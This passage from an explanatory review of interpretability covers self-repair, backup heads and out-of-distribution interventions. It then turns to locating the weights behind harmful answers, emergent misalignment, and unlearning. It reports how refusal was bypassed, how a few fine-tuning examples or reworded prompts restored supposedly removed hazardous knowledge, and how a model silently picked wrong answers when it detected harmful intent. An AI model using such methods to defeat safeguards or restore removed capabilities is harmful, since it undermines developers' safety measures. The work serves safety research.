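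The MLP blocks' share of the repair doesn't require any backup. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. If we remove the first, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced much of this effect to small sets of neurons, which differed between prompts. In the case they examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. Freezing a fixed list of neurons therefore can't prevent the effect.

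Rushing and Nanda also extended the evidence for repair to single attention heads and ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The models partly compensated for the removal of many later-layer heads, and sometimes did better without the head, but the amount of repair varied so much between tokens that an average is a poor guide to any one prediction.

Even heads in the last layer showed repair when no attention or MLP block came after them. The only possible cause was normalization, which enlarges everything that remains if removing a head shrinks the stream. If normalization divides the stream by S before the removal and by S′ afterwards, L is the original logit and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

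(S/S′ − 1) · L + (S/S′) · ΔD

If a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough, and elsewhere describe it as 30% of the repair, which is a different quantity.

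*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some cancellation between layers is part of a model's normal operation. The researchers compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such vectors have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers scaled a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer therefore also removes some of the correction, which would make the total effect smaller than the direct effect. GPT-2, the subject of much of the research on backup heads, did not show this pattern, so backup heads and this correction probably have different causes.

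There is good evidence of actual backups in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the name in the Mary-and-John task. The margin in favour of the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, which still leaves odds of about 10 to 1. Eight other heads had raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the main heads again and held those eight at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads fixed would have made no difference if their outputs had not changed, so this test distinguishes compensation from redundancy.

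One way to find backups that nobody has identified is to measure the effect of removing each head before and after removing the main ones, then rank heads by the increase. This takes only two runs per head for each prompt, plus two shared runs. Given one of the eight known backups and one other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the experimenter has to know the main heads already, and the method was much weaker in twelve further tests on four kinds of mechanism, where the correlation between a head's rank and the repair it carried out averaged only 0.12.

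Even in this well-studied circuit, the heads labelled "backup" don't all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight mattered about as much after the main heads were removed as before. Replacing another lowered performance by 0.05 before the main heads were removed and by 0.31 afterwards. Gong and colleagues mostly report results for the group as a whole, so both findings can be right.

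Holding later components and the normalization factor fixed prevents compensation, but it also removes any effect that a component has through later ones. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Reporting only direct effects would make those layers look unimportant, so it is better to report both.

### Replaceability depends on what comes next

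If two heads have similar weights or write similar vectors, it seems reasonable to expect that one could replace the other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, tested this by removing one head, multiplying another head's output by whatever number did most to repair the damage, and computing

recovery = 1 − (damage after rescaling / damage after removal)

If removing a head shifts the predictions by 0.010 and rescaling another reduces the shift to 0.004, recovery is 60%.

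In an image classifier, similarity between two heads' weights, outputs or attention patterns had almost no correlation with recovery. A measure of how sensitive the later layers were to each head predicted recovery much better. In a second image model, its correlation with recovery was 0.47, compared with at most 0.28 for any measure that didn't use the later layers. Two heads can write very different vectors and still be interchangeable if later layers respond to both in the same way.

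The best replacement also changed from image to image. For each removed head, the researchers compared five candidates on 32 images, and the most frequent winner came first on only 31% of them, nearly the same as if winners were picked at random. The choice wasn't just noise, though, because the winner stayed the same 83% of the time when an image's colour was changed slightly. Anyone claiming that two heads are interchangeable therefore needs to specify for which inputs.

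Larger language models seem to have more replaceable heads. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best replacement recovered 27% of the damage on average at 1.5 billion parameters and 44% at 14 billion. Larger models offer more heads to choose from, but recovery still rose from 16% to 27% when the researchers allowed only two candidates. Testing one head at a time may therefore underestimate a head's role more in larger models. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers chose the best rescaling for each input, and a model may not make that adjustment on its own.

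Even if each head can be replaced on its own, a model may also not be able to lose several at once, because two removed heads may depend on the same replacement. In the last layer of an image model, which has 12 heads, the researchers could test all 1,364 sets of three, six or nine heads. With the best sets of six, the predictions had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.013 from the original model's. Keeping the six heads with the highest individual importance scores gave 0.051, about four times as much.

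### States that no ordinary input produces

A substitute can raise the loss by feeding misleading information to later components. It can also produce exactly the result the experimenter predicted, but through a computation the model never normally uses.

Combining parts of familiar states can easily produce an unfamiliar one. Suppose a model's ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it lies 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for almost any shape the ordinary states fill, copying single coordinates between them eventually produces a state outside it.

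The study also tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two kinds of input, replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned set of directions between two runs. All three moved the model's internal vectors measurably away from their ordinary distribution. The study didn't test ablation with a constant.

A small network shows how this can mislead. It receives four numbers and sorts inputs into two classes:

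| Class | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

One of the network's neurons computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. It outputs zero for all four examples. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron now outputs 0.5, every other neuron in its layer outputs zero, and the network outputs A. This answer comes entirely from a neuron that plays no part in recognizing class A, but an experimenter would probably conclude that the added vector shows how the network recognizes that class.

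The same kind of change can also look harmless in one context and have an effect in another. An extended version of the network gives a third answer, C, only if a number from the context is at least 1. After the intervention, any number above 0.75 is enough. Tests that use only values of 0.75 or lower would not show the difference.

A result can still be right when a vector has moved far from its ordinary distribution, because the move may be in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. The result is more suspect if some neurons fire only in the altered run, or if the effect disappears when the experimenter moves the vector back into the ordinary range, as it does in the example.

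Grant and colleagues modify methods that learn which directions to swap by adding a training penalty that keeps the altered vectors close to ordinary ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance between altered and ordinary vectors without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, the penalty cut that distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on new classes. The method needs a collection of ordinary vectors with known properties as targets, and it doesn't guarantee that unused pathways stay inactive. For simple ablations, Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing normalization or replacing outputs with something other than zero, since zero changes the size of the stream most.

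### Agreement that stops at the test data

A substitute that matches the original on the test data may still behave differently on other data. This matters because researchers often simplify a model to predict what it will do in new situations.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as "([]){}". The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the models had to predict the type of the next closing bracket. The models were perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

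The researchers then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the main directions of variation in its queries and keys. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, their predictions often differed, although the original still performed almost perfectly. The main directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket sat at an odd or even depth. Those features were enough for the familiar arrangements, but the original relied on finer distinctions in the new ones.

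Another simplification, which made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, failed in the opposite direction. The simplified model matched the original on familiar and new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so someone who studied it would have overestimated the original. A simplified model that matches the original on one kind of new data may therefore differ from it on another.

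The same thing happened with models that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and simplified one head at a time. Simplifying a head that seemed to be an induction head left 75% of the original's correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in languages the model hadn't seen. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and Java with deeper nesting showed no clear gap. The models were small and each test simplified only one component, so the size of the gap in a large model is unknown.

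Fitting the substitute on more varied data may help, but the simplification can still remove a feature that matters for new cases if that feature accounts for too little variation. The more reliable remedy is to compare the two models on data that differs from the fitting data in the way relevant to the claim. To do this, the experimenter must know in advance what kind of new situation to worry about and have examples of it.

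### Checks for a published claim

A reader can test a claim about where a computation happens by asking these questions in order:

1. What did the experimenters put in the part's place? If they used only zeros, much of the drop may come from the zeros themselves.
2. Did random parts of the same size do less damage, and did other tasks suffer less? Otherwise the drop may reflect general harm.
3. If replacing a part had little effect, did they also replace it together with parts that do similar work?
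4. If several parts each seem to account for most of the behaviour, do their shares add up to far more than 100%?
5. Did they measure the effect both with later parts free to respond and with those parts and normalization frozen?
6. Does the result hold with a different substitute, and without neurons that stay silent on ordinary inputs?
7. Does it hold on data unlike the data that they used to find the part or fit the substitute?

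## Tests for harmful behaviour and hazardous knowledge in ordinary models

Suppose an experimenter replaces a small part of a language model, and the model then scores much lower on a test of dangerous knowledge or harmful behaviour. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have kept it but lost the ability to turn it into a harmful answer. It may just refuse more often, or the replacement may have made it worse at everything.

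These explanations predict different results on further tests:

| What the replacement did | Harmful requests, with refusal bypassed | Other questions on the same subject | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed knowledge | Answers lack correct details | Answers lack correct details | Normal |
| Disabled harmful answers | No usable answer | Normal | Normal |
| Increased refusal | Full answers return | Normal, once refusal is bypassed | Normal, apart from some needless refusals |
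| Damaged the model generally | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Refusal isn't always easy to recognize. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The model can't have lost any knowledge, because its weights were unchanged, and changing one internal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The model had picked the wrong option instead of declining to answer, so a search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have missed the refusals.

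General damage to a model can also look like a loss of specific knowledge. On a multiple-choice test, Seo and Kim's models seemed to have lost their knowledge of cyberattacks, when in fact they had mostly stopped writing anything. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models by pushing the models' internal vectors in chosen directions. They found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage this does to written answers.

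### Scoring single weights

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran tests relevant to all four explanations. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, all trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They replaced single weights, the smallest components of a model.

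They first bypassed the models' refusal and collected harmful answers to 412 requests. Then they gave each weight W the score

I = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful answer, −log p(answer | request), and the score is an average over all the answers. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −I. If I is negative, the harmful answer becomes less likely without the weight. If I is positive, it becomes more likely. The attribution methods that Li and Subramani used rely on the same approximation, but they apply it to the outputs of components.

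Many methods for removing weights use only the size of such a score. Orgad and colleagues also keep the sign to distinguish weights that help produce harmful answers from weights that work against them.

A weight that helps to produce harmful answers may also help to produce every other kind of answer. The researchers therefore scored all the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions with harmless answers. This time they ignored the sign, to protect any weight with a large influence in either direction. They took the weights with the strongest negative scores on harmful answers, subtracted those with the largest scores on harmless ones, and set the rest of that list to zero. With some invented scores, the procedure works like this:

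| Weight | Score on harmful answers | Size of score on harmless answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | 0.001 | Set to zero |
| B | −0.12 | 0.200 | Keep, because harmless answers need it |
| C | +0.10 | 0.001 | Keep, because it works against harmful answers |
| D | −0.0001 | 0.001 | Keep, because it hardly matters |

The final list contained about 0.0005 to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

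Because this method averages each weight's scores over all 412 answers, it favours weights that help with many harmful answers and is likely to miss those that store the details of any particular one. Suppose a weight helps to supply a fact that only one answer needs, and its score on that answer is −0.4. Its average score is then about −0.001, a hundredth of weight A's.

### Harmful answers after the weights were gone

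Orgad and colleagues tested the altered models on a separate collection of harmful requests in five categories: malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1. To score high, an answer had to be specific and relevant and comply with the request, so both refusals and nonsense would score close to zero.

The researchers bypassed refusal in several ways. In the main tests, which used some of the strongest known attacks, harmfulness fell sharply in all three models. The results of five further attacks varied more. These are the smallest and largest reductions for each model:

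| Model | Smallest reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.425 to 0.239 (44%) | 0.238 to 0.001 (over 99%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.204 to 0.083 (59%) | 0.150 to 0.001 (over 99%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.224 to 0.153 (32%) | 0.337 to 0.002 (over 99%) |

Llama's reduction was smallest under an attack with adjustable strength. At one intermediate strength, the altered model scored slightly higher than the original (0.245 against 0.218). Removing the weights made harmful answers much rarer under most attacks but did not reliably prevent them.

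More refusal explains part of the fall, since the altered models often went back to refusing under attacks that had worked on the originals. But when the researchers also prevented refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent or endlessly repeated text, which increased refusal can't explain. The scoring method therefore matters, because one measure from earlier work counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack and would have counted such text as harmful.

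The models still did well on most other tasks, even though incoherent text would normally suggest general damage. Orgad and colleagues ran 17 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, maths, programming and instruction following. Scores stayed largely intact, and instruction following dropped the most. The altered models were also more cautious, and refused more of the harmless questions about financial advice.

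The researchers chose how many weights to remove by finding the setting that preserved the most accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while keeping harmfulness below 0.1 on a validation set. If no setting achieved this, they accepted a relative loss of up to 10% on TriviaQA. Good results on TriviaQA and the validation requests therefore partly reflect this selection, so the other benchmarks and the separate harmful requests are better evidence.

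### Whether the effect is specific to these weights

As one control, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights, matching the original list in the number taken from each weight matrix and the distribution of weight sizes. Across three random draws, this had almost no effect on harmful answers or ordinary tasks, so the number of weights removed can't explain the main result. But this control is easy to pass, because removing a random 0.001% of a large model's weights rarely has much effect.

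Another control left the top-ranked weights in place and removed the next group of the same size. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the top group did. The difference was small in Llama and under weaker attacks, and larger in the Qwen models and under stronger attacks. In Llama, removing the lower-ranked group damaged instruction following more than removing the top group. The ranking is therefore informative, but the results don't show a sharp boundary between weights that support harmful answers and weights that don't.

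The researchers tested whether different kinds of harm depend on the same weights by scoring weights on one category of harmful request and testing the model on another. They excluded any request that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. In almost every pairing, removing the weights for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. For example, removing weights chosen from malware requests also reduced hate speech.

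The lists of weights for different harms also overlapped considerably, while their overlap with the list for TriviaQA was close to zero. The low overlap with TriviaQA is less informative than it looks, because the method subtracts the weights that matter most for ordinary answers and so removes much of what the lists for harmful and harmless tasks might have shared. The transfer of the behavioural effect is stronger evidence for a common mechanism.

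It's less clear whether the mechanism represents harm in general or helps the model answer any kind of request it has learned to refuse. The extra refusals on financial advice fit the second explanation better, since those questions were harmless but close to topics that models learn to treat with caution. Orgad and colleagues interpret these refusals in much the same way.

### Facts were harder to separate

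The method might be able to isolate any ability, in which case its success with harmful answers would be weak evidence about how models organize them. Orgad and colleagues therefore used the same procedure to look for weights that support factual knowledge. They scored the weights on the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and removed different numbers of weights.

In all three models, harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. The researchers conclude that factual knowledge isn't separable in this way, unlike harmful generation. They don't claim that harmful generation is the only separable ability.

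Removing the weights for harmful answers spared facts, but removing the weights for facts also reduced harmful answers. This is a single dissociation, unlike the double dissociation in the monkey experiments, so harmful generation may simply be more fragile than factual recall. An experimenter could test this by increasing random damage until ordinary scores began to fall, then checking whether harmful answers had already disappeared.

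The averaging problem may also have affected this control. With 1,000 unrelated questions, a weight that stores one fact gets a tiny average score, so the method tends to find weights that help answer factual questions in general. Removing those could easily damage many other abilities. A single body of knowledge, such as the biology of one group of viruses, might be easier to separate than general knowledge.

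Other evidence suggests that even individual facts are hard to remove cleanly. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both when the model recalls the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools could also affect its knowledge of the Bible. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), removing a fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that helped a model to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it answered Borges instead of García Márquez. The remaining neurons apparently still pointed towards a famous Latin American writer.

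### The effect of alignment training

Models learn most of what they know in pretraining, where they are trained to predict large amounts of text. Developers then give them alignment training, which includes teaching them to refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training. They removed different numbers of weights and measured how much harmful answers decreased for a given loss of factual accuracy.

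With the loss on TriviaQA limited to 5 percentage points, harmfulness could be reduced by 92.2% in the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 47.5% in the pretrained version. The aligned version also did better in the other model families tested.

OLMo 3 7B provides more detail because its developers released copies from each stage of training. The following figures come from tests with refusal bypassed, and allow a loss of up to 10 points on TriviaQA:

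| Latest stage of training | Greatest reduction in harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 38.5% |
| Learning to prefer some answers to others | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.6% |

After the first of these stages, removing weights reduced harmful answers mostly by strengthening refusal, so the reduction was smaller once the researchers bypassed refusal. After preference training, removing weights greatly reduced harmful answers even when the models couldn't refuse. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first adds refusal and later concentrates important parts of the model's ability to produce harmful answers in a small set of weights.

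The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of alignment from the effect of more training of any kind. Mistral 7B Instruct is a partial control, because its developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. With refusal bypassed, the researchers couldn't reduce its harmful answers without a significant loss of accuracy. But Mistral differs from the other models in many other ways. A better comparison would be between two copies of one model trained on the same amount of data, with safety examples for only one of them.

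If alignment training does cause the separation, the weights on the list are probably ones the aligned model needs to use dangerous knowledge in a harmful answer, rather than ones that store the knowledge. The pretrained model already had most of that knowledge, but no small set of weights could be removed from it with the same effect.

### What the altered models could still do

Orgad and colleagues tested this directly by comparing four abilities: producing a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, explaining why a request is harmful, and telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored the last ability as

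½ (share of harmful requests labelled harmful + share of harmless requests labelled harmless)

so a model that labelled everything harmful would get only 0.5.

The altered models largely kept their ability to explain and classify the requests, but the researchers could see this only after bypassing refusal. Before that, the models refused even these tasks, so the extra refusals looked like a loss of much of their understanding of harm.

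The models could still write sensible explanations about the same requests, which also makes general damage a less likely cause of the nonsense they produced when they tried to comply. But explaining why a poison is dangerous takes much less knowledge than describing how to make it, so the explanations can't show that the models still knew the details.

Fine-tuning provides better evidence about the details. When Orgad and colleagues trained the altered models on a small number of harmful examples, the models largely regained the ability to produce harmful answers, including to requests outside the training examples. Much of the knowledge must have remained, because a few examples could hardly have taught the models everything they needed for so many other requests. But some answers had the structure of a harmful answer without the useful content, so removing the weights may have destroyed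 some knowledge too.

The researchers could impair either refusal or harmful generation and leave the other largely intact, which is a double dissociation. The weights behind harmful generation were spread fairly broadly across the layers, so the location found here is a scattered set of weights rather than a particular head or layer.

Orgad and colleagues claim that these weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. If they kept only the listed weights and set all others to zero, the model would stop working, since writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, general knowledge and the ability to follow a request. The weights were necessary in the original model, but fine-tuning produced much the same behaviour without restoring them to their original values.

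### Preventing misbehaviour from spreading

The same method can be used to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts to misbehave in others. The experiment with 17 attention heads was an attempt to repair a model after such training. Orgad and colleagues instead removed weights before the training, to see whether this would stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

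They used three sets of 6,000 examples, one each for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. For each subject, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the remaining 1,000 prompts. They scored the weights on those answers, removed the highest-ranked ones from the original model, and then fine-tuned the reduced model on the same 5,000 examples.

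The altered models still learned to give bad advice on the subject they were trained on, but they gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one subject also limited the spread of misbehaviour after training on another. Removing random weights or the weights behind harmful answers did not have this effect. This suggests that emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests depend on different weights.

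The transfer between subjects is stronger evidence than the results within each subject, because the researchers chose the number of weights to remove by minimizing misalignment within a subject. The result is also harder to interpret because an answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, unrelated to the training subject and reasonably coherent. A damaged model that wrote more nonsense would therefore appear less misaligned. This probably does not explain the whole effect, since the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed largely intact, but the share of incoherent answers is worth checking separately.

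This experiment shows that the misbehaviour spreads less when certain weights are removed before fine-tuning. Unlike most substitution tests, it doesn't show which parts of a finished model produce the misbehaviour.

### Models trained to forget

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it to forget, a process called unlearning. They usually measure success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. According to *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), it contains 3,668 four-option questions whose answers stand in for harmful knowledge and capabilities.

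Earlier work had already given reasons to doubt that a lower score on this test means the knowledge is gone. A study listed by MATS, a research training programme, used sparse autoencoder features to make a model fail some of the biology questions. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to push them to negative values, which the features never normally take. Since the model could still answer when the features contributed nothing, the negative values probably work by adding a signal that interferes with the answer.

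*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Shone did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

In the usual test, the model chooses option A, B, C or D. 凤凰网 reports that some of the models scored close to 25% on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

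This is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found in damaged models, which could often pick the right option but not write it. Neither format is always more sensitive, so an experimenter who uses only one may conclude too early that the knowledge is gone.

Ranking the answers can also overestimate what a model knows, because the correct answer may sound more natural than the others even to someone who knows nothing about security. Without a baseline from a model that never learned the subject, we can't tell how much of the remaining performance comes from knowledge and how much from the wording.

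Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of the unlearned models with those of the original, which gave evidence that depends less on the wording. They found that small internal changes made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Changes that small are unlikely to contain many separate facts about cybersecurity, so the rest of the model probably still held them.

The knowledge seems to be hidden in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular kind of input appears. 凤凰网 reports that the methods that looked most successful on the usual test work this way. In the other models, the answer appears to form partway through the layers and is then suppressed near the output. Training happened to find these two ways of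 lowering the score, and the models aren't deliberately concealing anything.

Both mechanisms could mislead someone who used a substitution test to locate the lost knowledge. If a late component suppresses the answer, replacing that component changes the score greatly, so the test locates the suppression rather than the facts, which are stored elsewhere.

Two other studies recovered supposedly forgotten information without examining neurons. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were meant to have forgotten, then tested them on others that couldn't be worked out from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, according to 凤凰网. The two groups had to be separate because retraining could otherwise have taught the models the answers again.

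*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which models seemed to have forgotten information until the researchers changed the questions and prompts. The researchers recovered the information in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That maximum doesn't describe a typical case.

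### What a low score can establish

A low score after a replacement shows that the altered model no longer gives the harmful answer under the conditions of the test. If random replacements don't lower the score and the model keeps its other abilities, the result also shows that the original model relied on the replaced part for something fairly specific. How confident we can be that the capability is gone depends on how hard someone has tried to recover it.

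Recovering an answer is stronger evidence than failing to recover it. If an answer returns after a change that couldn't have supplied it, the knowledge was still in the model. A failed attempt may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the researchers didn't find the right change. For example, the nine models that failed Shone and Dunlap's ranking test could still contain some of the knowledge in a form that neither test detected.

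The tests also measure dangerous capabilities only indirectly. A model can choose the correct answer to a question about malware without being able to write working malware, let alone plan and carry out an attack. A model that gets the question wrong might still help an attacker who can check its suggestions and ask again. The classifier that Orgad and colleagues used comes closer to measuring practical help because it scores whole answers, but it scores them on whether they look specific and relevant, not on whether the instructions would work.

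Nearly all the experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable systems. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful generation became easier to separate as models grew, but they tested only a narrow range of sizes. Larger models may also have more ways to produce the same answer after losing one part. Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by training a capability into designated parts from the start, although Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

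## Whether a located capability can be removed

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps a developer delete it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly.

For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP blocks, five neighbouring layers at a time, to see how much of the correct answer's lost probability each group restored. Separately, they edited the fact at nine different layers with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit as

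(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit.

Edits did not work best at the layers where causal tracing found the largest effects, which suggests that tracing does not identify the best place to edit. At layer 6, where ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

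Those percentages exaggerate the contrast, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

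Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. An edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. Suppose three MLP blocks each add 2 to the logit for "Spain", and an edit in a later block adds 10 to the logit for "Sweden". The model now answers "Sweden" by 10 to 6, although all three blocks still add to the logit for "Spain". Replacing an answer is therefore a weak test of whether location matters for removal, and a better test is whether the old answer returns after the edit.

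Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran tests of that kind in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They identified the components that look up facts about a subject, rather than relying on causal tracing, and trained only those components to forget or change the facts. The changes carried over better to other question formats than changes at locations chosen by other methods, and were harder to reverse by retraining. This is compatible with the earlier result from Hase and colleagues, who measured how far an edit changed the answer, because Guo and colleagues also measured how well the change lasted.

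### Edits that work at random locations

Researchers also often take a successful edit as evidence that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how weak this evidence can be. They repeated an experiment that had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding vectors to 16 random heads worked much less well, so the chosen heads seemed to be the right place.

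The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the edits to favour truthful answers. Random sets of heads then often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own to achieve the same result. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

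A trained edit can supply a useful signal from any head whose output later layers use, even if that head is not normally involved in truthfulness. An experimenter who uses editing to support a claim about location should therefore train equally good edits at other locations.

### Whether a single fact has a location

Two papers at ICLR 2025 questioned whether single facts have a fixed location. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, took 1,000 facts, wrote each in five ways, and applied three locating methods to GPT-J, one that looks for neurons, one for layers, and one for chains of connected components. If a fact has one location, rewording it shouldn't change the result much. But the highest average overlap between the locations found for two wordings of the same fact was 37.3%.

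Huang and colleagues also compared the located neurons with random ones. Doubling the activations of the located neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 85.1% of facts, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Setting the activations to zero lowered that probability for 72.4% of facts, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. These percentages include changes of any size, so the located neurons may still have had larger effects.

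*Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that many facts don't have a fixed set of neurons, and proposes that the neurons involved depend on the query. In Llama 3 8B, a method based on this idea erased facts 8 to 9% better than two existing methods. A developer who disables the neurons used for one wording of a query may therefore leave the fact available through another.

Huang and colleagues conclude that capabilities can be localized but individual facts can't. When they averaged each neuron's score over a dataset of school maths problems, the overlap rose to 96%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average can be stable even if individual problems depend on different neurons. For single facts, low overlap shows that these three methods don't find a stable location, but a better method might.

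### Personal details planted in known weights

When a method fails to locate a fact, it is hard to tell whether the method is bad or the fact has no location, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores anything. Comparing methods shows only whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the fact would be stored.

They continued training two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of most of the model's weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. The task was then to make the model forget three groups and remember the other three.

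Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they targeted weights very imprecisely, and attacks brought the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues used the true location, even a simple method removed the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks much better. Knowing the location can therefore help a great deal if the location is correct and training has kept the knowledge there.

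Experimenters could also use models like these to calibrate substitution tests. They could run a test without seeing the list of planted weights, then count how many of them it found. Restoring weights to their values from just before the planting would be better than setting them to zero, because the same weights also hold much of what the model learned earlier, and restoring them would remove less of it.

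### Selective gradient masking

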